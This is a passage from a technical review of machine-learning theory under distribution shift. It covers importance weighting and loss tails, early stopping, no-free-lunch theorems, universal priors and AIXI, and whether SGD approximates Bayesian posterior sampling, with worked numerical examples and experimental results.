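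Adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w − w₀‖² removes the exact equality, because the minimum then balances fit against distance from w₀, and the example weights affect that balance. In the example with three features, one model can be trained with equal weights and another with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On the new input (0, 0, 1), they predict 0.33 and 0.34 for μ = 0.01, and 0.20 and 0.30 for μ = 1. But with the larger penalty, their outputs on x₁ are only 0.47 and 0.63, although its label is 1.

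Zhai and colleagues prove that, for wide networks with squared loss, if a penalised, reweighted network reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε, plus the error from finite width. A penalty can therefore make a large difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In the MNIST test, all three methods converged to the same point with a penalty of μ = 0.1. With μ = 10, they ended at different points, and none of them fitted the data.

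For a linear model, the bound follows from the inequality ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖r‖/s, since ‖r‖ = √(2nε) when the average loss over n inputs is ε. With 50,000 inputs of length at most 1, s is at most 1, so the inequality cannot guarantee predictions within 0.1 of each other unless the average loss is below about 10⁻⁷. The theorem may therefore not rule out an effect from reweighting, even when the loss looks negligible on a training curve.

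For logistic loss, the penalised network predicts the same class as the maximum-margin linearised network wherever the linearised network's output exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training loss. Reducing the loss from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ lowers this threshold by only about a third. As the loss falls, the guarantee reaches inputs near the decision boundary last, and a shift can concentrate the deployment data there.

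### The tail of the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the culprit is the exponential tail of the loss and not overparameterisation. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already shown that the tail matters: gradient descent tends to the maximum margin for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of m, but not for losses with heavier tails. Wang and colleagues therefore use a polynomial-tailed loss, which has an ordinary shape below a threshold β and equals

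1/(m − (β − 1))^α

above it, for some α > 0. They prove that on separable data, gradient descent tends to the direction that minimises Σ qᵢ/mᵢ^α among vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. The example weights appear in this expression, so they affect the limit.

In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), take α = 1. In the tail, the slope of the loss is proportional to 1/m², so each parameter grows like the cube root of the product of t and its example's weight. With weights of 100 and 1, the ratio of the parameters tends to 100^(1/3), or 4.64, instead of 1. The resulting classifier and the maximum-margin classifier agree on both training examples but assign opposite classes to the input (−1, 2).

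Zhai and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss on their six images for 10 million epochs. With logistic loss, the directions of the weighted and unweighted solutions came within about 0.06 of each other before the loss became too small for the computer to represent and training stopped. With the polynomial-tailed loss, the gap was above 0.22 and still growing.

To find out whether the weights also improve accuracy, Wang and colleagues analysed a model of label shift. Each class forms a cluster in a space with many more dimensions than examples, and the cluster centres are perpendicular, so learning one reveals nothing about the other. In training, the majority class has τ times as many examples as the minority class, and in deployment the classes are equally common. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier aligns so weakly with the minority centre that it misclassifies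 at least a quarter of that class. Since that class makes up half of the deployment data, the classifier's overall error is at least 1/8.

In the same setting, the error of the classifier from the polynomial-tailed loss with α = 1 can tend to zero if the minority examples get a weight of about τ³. The unbiased importance weight is only τ, so with an imbalance of 10:1, the theorem's weight is about 1,000 instead of 10. The cube arises because an example with weight q ends up with m proportional to q^(1/3), so its pull on the parameters, q/m², is also proportional to q^(1/3). The majority has τ times as many examples, so the two classes pull equally when q^(1/3) = τ.

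These theorems describe an extreme regime. In the case Wang and colleagues work out, the number of examples grows like d^0.2 and the imbalance like d^0.15, where d is the number of dimensions. At those rates, 10,000 examples with an imbalance of 1,000:1 would correspond to 10²⁰ dimensions. However, their simulation with 100 examples and a million dimensions shows the same ordering. Cubed weights gave the lowest error at every imbalance, and unbiased weights also did well when the imbalance was small.

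They also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. A second task was to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four groups of very unequal size. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, averaged over ten runs, for α = 1. Cross-entropy has an exponential tail, and the larger weights are the unbiased ones raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

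| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Unbiased weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Larger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Unbiased weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Larger weights, stopped early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

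When training continued past a perfect fit, weights improved results with the polynomial-tailed loss on both tasks but made no difference with cross-entropy. After tuning α and the power of the weights, Wang and colleagues reached 67.3% on the animals, compared with 57.8% for weighted cross-entropy, which is the gain of up to 9 points that they report. The gain over unweighted cross-entropy is about 7 points, and part of it comes from tuning.

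A competing loss that rescales and shifts the outputs by class did slightly better, at 69.3%, after an equally thorough search. Because exp(−(m − log q)) = q·exp(−m), the shift alone is equivalent to an example weight and drops out in the limit, but the rescaling does not. Discarding examples also worked on CelebA, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 43% to 72%, while importance weighting with cross-entropy left it at 43%.

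### Stopping early

The equalities concern the end of training, and the paths that lead there do depend on the weights. In the example with three features, gradient flow from zero has the following errors at t = 2:

| Example weights | Error on x₁ | Error on x₂ | Prediction on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Both predictions eventually become 1/3. A model stopped at t = 2 fits the example with the larger weight better and the other one worse. Like a penalty, early stopping gives the weights an effect because it keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly.

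In Wang and colleagues' table, early stopping improved weighted cross-entropy on CelebA from 79.3% to 84.9%, a larger gain than the polynomial-tailed loss brought without early stopping. They chose the stopping point by weighted accuracy on validation data, which requires some knowledge of the deployment groups. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also lists L2 penalties and batch normalisation, a rescaling of the signals inside the network, as partial remedies, but notes that their effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. Byrd and Lipton had found this perplexing, because the strength of a penalty then determines how much of the intended correction for the shift takes effect.

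Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets reweighting beat ERM on some easier tasks, but they cite large comparisons, including WILDS, in which it brought no significant improvement on most real applications.

### Recent tests, including pretrained models

Newer experiments support the fading effect but also show that ordinary training can be far from the limit. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10, and again found that the weights mattered early in training and then lost their effect.

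In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image and language networks, ResNet-50 and BERT. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer from scratch on held-out data. This layer is a linear classifier with logistic loss, the kind of model that Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes. Yet after ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had not converged to the maximum-margin solution. The smallest margin in a group also correlated only weakly with accuracy on that group, with coefficients between −0.14 and 0.53. In these networks, the maximum-margin solution is therefore a poor predictor of the classifier that training produces.

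The balance of the groups in the held-out data explained most of the results. Retraining helped when those data were better balanced than the original training set, but generally did not help otherwise. Hill and colleagues controlled the balance by removing examples, which the equivalence theorems do not cover.

Group DRO can also make a large difference in practice. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists results on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 41.7% under ERM to 74.5%. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.9%. Both methods used group labels in the validation data for tuning and early stopping, so the comparison doesn't contradict a theorem about training to convergence.

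*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that Group DRO improved average accuracy across groups in most cases on small datasets. In one synthetic task, the network at first misclassified nearly all minority examples. After Group DRO, it classified about half of them correctly but did worse on the majority.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) fine-tuned a small network pretrained on ImageNet to classify CT scans from several hospitals. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.835 for group DRO with a penalty that keeps the group weights from becoming too unequal, and 0.804 for weighted cross-entropy.

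Weights can also be applied during pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reweighted the pretraining tasks so that rare ones counted more. This had a negligible effect for one family of task distributions. It helped somewhat, mainly under large shifts, for another family that produces extreme tasks more often.

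## All possible targets: no free lunch and universal priors

Weighted and unweighted training can be equivalent because they produce the same predictor. The no-free-lunch theorem establishes a much weaker equivalence, that all learning rules perform equally well on average over every possible target, where a target assigns a correct label to every input. Solomonoff's theory of induction instead assumes that simple targets are more probable than complicated ones, and its equivalences hold up to a constant.

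### Error on unseen inputs

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judged learners by their off-training-set error, the probability of a wrong answer on an input that does not occur in the training set. Suppose that there are finitely many inputs and two labels, and that every target counts equally. Then for any learning rule, any distribution over inputs and any training set that leaves some inputs out,

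average off-training-set error over all targets = ½

For any unseen input x, we can group the possible targets into pairs that differ only in the label of x. Both targets in a pair produce the same training set, so the learner gives x the same label in both cases and is right in exactly one of them.

In the earlier example with two features, the training set covers two of the four possible inputs, so four targets remain, one for each way of labelling (0, 1) and (1, 0). The table gives the accuracy of each possible choice on the two unseen inputs, if both are equally likely:

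| Learner selects | Target is x₁ | Target is x₂ | Target is 1 only if both are 1 | Target is 1 if either is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x₂ | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 if either is 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The learners that select x₁ and x₂ are equal on average, although they disagree on both unseen inputs.

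The theorem also covers procedures nobody would use, such as anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation tests several candidate methods on held-out parts of the training data and keeps the best one, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Each is a fixed rule for turning training sets into predictors, so both have the same average error. Wolpert (2020) concludes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse, if one weights each win by its size.

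The equality depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. Under squared loss, predicting ½ on an unseen input gives a loss of ¼ whatever the target, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average loss of ½. Wolpert notes that some algorithms are therefore better than others a priori under this loss. In the example, ridge regression with a small penalty predicts about ½ on both unseen inputs, so its average loss is about half that of a learner that uses only one of the features.

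Testing only on unseen inputs is an extreme distribution shift. The test distribution assigns zero probability to every training input, so the training and test distributions have disjoint supports, and the learner's correct predictions on training inputs don't count toward its accuracy. If all four inputs are equally likely and the test includes the two seen ones, a learner that keeps the training labels averages 75%, and one that reverses them averages 25%. Both average 50% when tested only on the two unseen inputs.

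The effect of excluding seen inputs depends on how often inputs repeat. A new photograph is almost never identical to one in the training set, so for photographs the off-training-set error is nearly the same as the ordinary error under P. In such a domain, the uniform average over targets makes learning impossible, and excluding seen inputs contributes very little.

Learning theory nevertheless contains guarantees that hold for every target. For example, a rule that is fixed in advance and is right on only half of all inputs will fit 20 random training examples less than once in a million tries. Even so, a perfect fit is not good evidence for the rule when all targets count equally, because nearly every target in a large domain makes the rule about 50% accurate, so the rare perfect fit is almost always luck. The guarantee gives the probability of a good fit for a fixed target, while Wolpert's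 result gives the expected error once the fit has occurred. Wolpert therefore denies that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample together make a low off-training-set error probable.

### The uniform average over targets

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that the uniform average is an assumption that rules out learning from the start. It makes every label an independent coin flip. If a learner has seen 999 of 1,000 inputs and all had label 0, the last input still has a 50% chance of label 1. If one instead treats every overall frequency of label 1 as equally likely, which sounds just as impartial, that chance is 1 in 1,001.

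Some other distributions over targets give the same result as the uniform one, but they must have a similar symmetry, so they don't answer the objection.

In his later account, Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over targets as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that real targets follow it. How well an algorithm generalises depends on how well it matches the true distribution over targets, so anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is assuming something about that distribution. Pointing out that real targets are not uniformly distributed does not justify the preference, because as many non-uniform distributions favour one algorithm as favour the other.

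Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting all those distributions equally repeats the disputed assumption one level up. They also doubt that a probability distribution over targets has a clear meaning. If it expresses someone's beliefs, that person doesn't have to make it uniform, and if it describes physical chances, nobody has explained what process generates them. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform average, and his critics don't have to justify an alternative.

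They keep the weaker claim that any learner using only data does badly on some target where another learner does well. For example, a learner that selects x₁ fails completely if the target is x₂. This claim needs no average, and it is enough to show that every such learner has an inductive bias. It is also the part of the theorem that matters most for distribution shift, because when two predictors fit the training data but disagree on an unseen input, each is right for some target consistent with the data.

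Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. For ERM, the model is a class of functions F. One can justify ERM relative to F because, with enough examples from P, it comes close to the best function in F, whereas a rule that maximises the training error does not. The person who chooses F supplies the bias, so the theorem gives no reason to consider the two rules equally sensible. But this justification covers only error under P, and in the two-feature example all four functions in F have the same error under P.

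### Compressible targets

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue instead, on empirical grounds, that real targets are far simpler than uniformly drawn ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data. There are few short programs, so at most one bit string in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. A uniform average over targets is therefore almost entirely over targets that no program can compress much.

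A trained classifier can show that a set of labels is compressible. If it gives the correct label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), a standard code can store all the labels in about

Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits

plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. For example, 50,000 labels from ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits without compression. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 7,600 bits, so it compresses the labels if its own description takes less than about 158,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Goldblum and colleagues compressed small trained networks for this purpose and found large savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of the tables of non-image data that they tried. Uniformly drawn labels would almost never permit such savings.

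They also found a matching preference in the networks. They trained convolutional networks on tables on subjects such as airline delays, with the columns arranged as the pixels of an image. The networks generalised well, although neighbouring pixels had no special relation. In another test, untrained GPT-2 language models with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

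Such a preference supports a guarantee. If a rule has a description of K bits, then with probability 1 − δ over n training examples,

error under P ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a rule that fits the examples perfectly has an error of at most 8.4% if K is 1,000 bits, and 26% if K is 10,000. This guarantee again applies only to error under P. The functions x₁ and x₂ both have very short descriptions, so the guarantee covers them equally well, yet they give opposite answers on (0, 1). Low complexity is a good answer to the claim that all learners are equal on average, but it gives no basis for choosing between two simple rules that agree in training.

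### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a complete method of prediction. In his setting, a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. A version of no free lunch also holds here. Three bits can form eight sequences, and there are 128 deterministic rules for guessing each bit from the ones before it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that every one of these rules makes no errors on one sequence, one error on three sequences, two errors on three, and three errors on one.

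Solomonoff's prior is not uniform over sequences. Take a universal computer, one that can simulate any other, that reads its program bit by bit and cannot erase what it has written. Feed it random coin flips as a program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if the computer has read no more of it than it needed to write x. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth to the sum and a 30-bit program about a billionth, so the shortest programs dominate. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1)/M(x). No computer can calculate M exactly, but a computer can approximate it from below, getting closer as it tries more programs.

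One prior dominates another if its probability for every sequence is at least some fixed positive fraction of the other's. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, M dominates every prior ρ that a program can approximate from below:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x)

where K(ρ) is the complexity of ρ. This includes the uniform prior, which gives every sequence of n bits the probability 2^(−n).

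The usual measure of success here is log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was ½ and 10 bits if it was about 0.001. Suppose the uniform prior has a complexity of 50 bits. On a million random bits, the uniform prior has a log loss of a million bits, and M's loss is at most 50 bits higher. On a million zeros, the uniform prior's loss is still a million bits, while M's is no more than the length of a short program that prints zeros. So M dominates the uniform prior, but not vice versa.

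This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, which is about the number of errors. Averaged over all sequences, guesses based on M are also wrong half the time. Wolpert dismisses attempts to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory, arguing that they just assume a particular prior. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that M will predict well. Dominance is the weaker claim that on each sequence M will do nearly as well as any predictor that a program can approximate. This claim requires no assumption about which sequences are likely.

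### When the source changes midway

The probabilities that a predictor gives to successive bits multiply to its probability for the whole sequence, so its total log loss is −log₂ of that probability. If M₁ and M₂ are two priors with

M₁(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M₂(x) for every sequence x

then taking logarithms gives

total loss of M₁ ≤ total loss of M₂ + c bits

for every sequence of any length. With c = 100, the average extra loss over a million predictions is at most 0.0001 bits. Neither P nor Q appears in the inequality. If the first half of the sequence comes from P and the second half from Q, the bound is the same, even if the supports are disjoint or an adversary chooses the second half.

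But the bound doesn't limit when the loss occurs, so all c bits may come just after the change. Suppose that both priors consider only two possibilities: zeros forever, or 1,000 zeros followed by ones forever. M₂ gives each a probability of ½, and M₁ gives the switch a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. The inequality holds with c = 19. Both priors predict the first 1,000 bits perfectly, so a test on those bits would find no difference between them. If the switch then happens, M₂ loses 1 bit on the next prediction and M₁ loses 20, so the full 19-bit difference comes in one step.

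The same 19 bits could also allow 19 predictions in a row on which M₁ only guesses while M₂ is certain and right. If M₁ was ahead of M₂ by some amount before the change, its loss after the change can exceed M₂'s by that amount plus c without violating the bound.

The size of c depends on the computer that defines the prior. For two universal computers, c is at most about the length of the program that lets one simulate the other. The number of wrong predictions on a sequence that follows a fixed rule is at most a multiple of the length of its shortest program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that every program can be longer than m bits on an unnatural computer, and then there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. So a constant that is negligible over an infinite sequence can exceed the number of predictions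 in any real deployment.

### Three definitions of a universal prior

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) works out how three definitions of a universal prior relate. Solomonoff's definition gives one prior for each universal computer. Leonid Levin's universal mixture is a weighted sum of all the priors that a program can approximate from below, with positive weights that a program can also approximate from below. The third definition is any prior in this family that dominates all the others.

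A Solomonoff prior and a universal mixture were already known to dominate each other. Wood and colleagues proved that the two definitions produce the same class of priors, apart from the probability of the empty sequence. Every Solomonoff prior is a mixture because each program for a universal computer consists of a code that selects a computer to simulate, followed by a program for that computer. A 5-bit code, for example, gives the selected computer a weight of 2^(−5). To prove the converse, they constructed, for any given weights, a universal computer whose codes have the lengths needed to reproduce those weights.

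The class of dominant priors is strictly larger than the class of priors that universal computers generate. In Solomonoff's construction, some programs write x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 always add up to less than the probability of x. Wood and colleagues change a dominant prior so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly ½ each. The new prior still dominates all the others, but its two first-bit probabilities add up to 1, so no universal computer generates it. The convergence proofs need only dominance, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of the smaller class have any benefit.

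Equality of the first two classes means that any prior one can obtain by choosing a computer can also be obtained by choosing weights. Two priors within the class may still make different predictions, because they are equivalent only up to a constant.

### Inputs that never arrive

The c-bit bound covers only the sequence that a predictor observes. Suppose that the sequence consists of labelled inputs with two features, x₁ and x₂, and that one prior favours x₁ while another favours x₂. As long as only (0, 0) and (1, 1) arrive, both priors predict every label correctly. They may still assign probability near 1 to opposite labels for (0, 1), but this doesn't add to the loss of either because that input never arrives.

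A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 has the same limit. It concerns two predictors, M₁ and M₂, that have different priors and are given the same sequence. If M₁ gives positive probability to every event to which M₂ does, then their predictions merge on almost every sequence drawn from M₂, meaning that the total variation distance between their probabilities for the entire remaining future goes to zero. If M₁ and M₂ are ordinary probability distributions, the condition holds whenever M₁ dominates M₂.

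QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture that includes a proof, illustrates this with two people who watch the same coin. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. The distance between their predictions for the entire future is still 0.23, down from 0.99. It shrinks roughly like 5.85/√n, where n is the number of flips, so it takes about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01. (Strictly, the theorem covers coins drawn at random from one of the priors, and a different theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias.)

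Without this condition, the predictions may never merge. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads half the time and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time, the distance stays at 1 forever. The theorem also does not limit how long merging takes. In the example with the switch after 1,000 zeros, the two priors give the same prediction for each of the first 1,000 bits, but the distance between their predictions for the entire future is about ½ until the switch happens or fails to happen.

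### Agents that choose what they observe

In these results, the predictor does not influence the sequence, but an agent that acts can avoid the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter studied this problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards can count for less.

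Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, built from any computable policy, however poor, and an ordinary universal mixture over environments, U. A trap environment behaves exactly like U as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The new prior gives the trap a weight of 0.5 and U a weight of, say, 0.05. It is still universal because it contains every environment that U contains.

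While the agent follows the policy, the trap and U predict the same observations, so their relative weights can't change and the agent remains 10/11 certain of the trap. It values a deviation at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09, because only U can give it any reward afterwards. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as U predicts an average reward above 0.1 from doing so.

The total log loss of this prior exceeds that of U by at most 4.3 bits on any history, because 0.05 is about 2^(−4.3). A single deviation followed by a nonzero reward would refute the trap and bring the excess loss to the full 4.3 bits, but the agent never deviates. Two priors can thus be nearly equivalent as predictors of what an agent observes and still lead to entirely different actions.

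Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. This doesn't happen if the agent cares only about the next reward, because predicted losses further in the future then don't affect its choice. If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, another universal prior makes all actions look equally good to it. The choice of universal computer can therefore change AIXI's behaviour without limit, although it changes Solomonoff's predictions only up to a constant.

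AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong. Those actions are again inputs outside the support of its data, though here the agent's own prior determines the support. The bad priors are artificial, and one could try to exclude them by requiring a computer that has a short translation to and from some reference computer. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the choice to the reference computer.

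Extra exploration is a more direct remedy. An agent called BayesExp uses it, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it starts with. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous.

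## Stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

Solomonoff's prior comes from running random programs on a universal computer. A neural network with random weights defines a prior in a similar way. Each draw of the weights gives a function, and some functions come up far more often than others. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue that this prior accounts for most of the inductive bias of a trained network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights with gradients from small random batches of examples. They claim that SGD arrives at a given function with about the same probability as drawing random weights until a network fits the training data.

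### Two probabilities for one function

The prior probability of a function is the share of random weight settings that produce it. If the labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule removes every function that gets a training example wrong and rescales the rest:

posterior(f) = prior(f) / (total prior of all functions that fit the training data)

For example, if only two functions fit the training data, and random networks produce the first in 0.3% of draws and the second in 0.1%, their posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%. The SGD probability of a function is the share of training runs, each started from new random weights, that end at that function.

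In linear regression with noise-free labels, the two probabilities are exactly equal if the starting weights are drawn from the prior. The example with two coinciding features shows why. Gradient descent always changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so w₁ + w₂ moves to 1 while w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. In the posterior, the labels also fix the sum at 1, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. With standard Gaussian weights, both methods predict ½ on (1, 0) on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The two methods return each predictor with the same probability, so their expected error is the same under any shift. If gradient descent starts at zero instead, it always predicts ½ on (1, 0), so the two probabilities are no longer equal.

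In a nonlinear network, the equality is only approximate even at infinite width. For example, when the earlier one-hidden-layer ReLU network is trained on a single input with label 1, its output on a perpendicular input is positive in 59% of gradient-flow runs but in 68% of posterior draws. The two percentages differ because gradient flow also changes the input weights.

### How close the probabilities came

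Mingard and colleagues identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. The tasks were to separate even from odd digits in MNIST, two groups of garments in FashionMNIST, positive from negative film reviews, and two classes of ionosphere measurements. The training sets had 10,000 images, 45,000 reviews and 301 measurements. The networks were fully connected, convolutional or, for the reviews, recurrent.

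To estimate the SGD probabilities, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they approximated the posterior using the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. With squared loss they could sample directly, but cross-entropy required a further approximation.

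The most precise comparison used a fully connected network on MNIST with squared loss and a million samples from each method. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

A function's probability under SGD and its Bayesian posterior probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. This is close given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but SGD could still find a function in only 0.5% of runs when its posterior probability is 4%. The matches are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. Two methods that are most likely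 to err on the same few images will therefore agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions.

### What the "almost" concedes

Batch size affected the error of the trained networks, even though the posterior doesn't depend on it. With cross-entropy and Adam, a variant of SGD, the average error on MNIST was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They think the prior explains why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser accounts for some networks doing a little better than others.

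Their explanation for the agreement is heuristic. If the weight settings for one function fill a region of weight space billions of times larger than those for another, training is likely to reach the larger region from many more starting points, whatever path it takes. The argument needs such large differences in volume, and they tested this by randomising 20% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the differences smaller. The posterior's error was then 5.8% and the optimiser's 13.4%. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The approximation therefore depends on clean, easy data as much as on SGD.

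### Random networks and simple functions

Another way to test the role of the optimiser is to train without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a guess-and-check procedure that draws uniformly random weights until a network classifies all the training examples correctly, which is literally posterior sampling. They also used pattern search, which tries changes to the weights without computing a gradient. With few training examples, test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD. Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical for larger samples. Their conference slides show it on 16 MNIST images from two classes. If random networks matched each label with probability ½, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰.

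Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the source of this success in the architecture. They gave networks random weights and evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the networks' functions by the average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, the average order in a polynomial decomposition, and the size of the dictionary that a compression algorithm builds for the outputs. The three measures were closely correlated. Almost all random ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight magnitude.

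In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, by contrast, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in a tanh network turns gentle slopes into steps, whereas in a ReLU network without biases it only rescales the output. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying internal signals together raised it. The number of units per layer had no effect.

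Teney and colleagues also built a network that has no bias towards any frequency when its weights are random. Chiang and colleagues' result disappeared with this architecture, but held when Teney and colleagues changed the loss function. So random networks that fit the data generalise only if the architecture makes simple functions common and the target is simple.

In another test, they trained networks to predict a number from an image of a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. In the training data, the digit and the colour each determined the answer. Networks whose activations favoured low complexity used the colour, and those whose activations favoured medium complexity used the digit. When the activations favoured even higher complexity, accuracy on the digit fell again. As with the two coinciding features, the choice matters only under a shift that separates colour from digit.

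In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function from data. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights, and an outer loop adjusted the shape of the activation to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the learned shapes improved little on ReLU, and searches that began at ReLU ended close to GELU, a common smooth variant. When the network had to output the digit as a number instead of classifying it, the learned activations were clearly better. They also produced functions with more total variation, meaning that the output rose and fell more along lines between training inputs.

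On 16 tabular datasets, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activations closed the gap. A preference for smooth functions hurts when a small change in the input, such as from Friday to Saturday, should change the answer abruptly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that the role of simplicity bias differs even between types of image task.

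### Evidence that the optimiser matters

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) uses "volume hypothesis" to mean that networks would generalise as well under guess-and-check as under gradient descent. It treats the hypothesis as unproven for wide and deep networks, and studies it in matrix factorisation, where a network's weights are two matrices and its output is their product.

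A small case shows how the hypothesis can fail. Suppose that three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing. The simplest (lowest-rank) completion makes the fourth entry 1 as well. Let the model be the product of a 2 × k matrix and a k × 2 matrix, with random Gaussian entries scaled so that each entry of the product has variance 1. As k grows, the four entries of the product become independent. Guess-and-check can then match the known entries, but it fills in the fourth with a random number of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradient descent from very small weights fills in a value close to 1, because the strongest pattern in the known entries grows first and is enough to fit them.

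The advantage comes from both the gradients and the small starting weights. If k is large and gradient descent starts from weights as large as those in the prior, it barely changes the fourth entry, and the result is as random as with guess-and-check. The results of experiments that compare SGD with a posterior therefore depend on whether the starting weights have the same scale as the prior.

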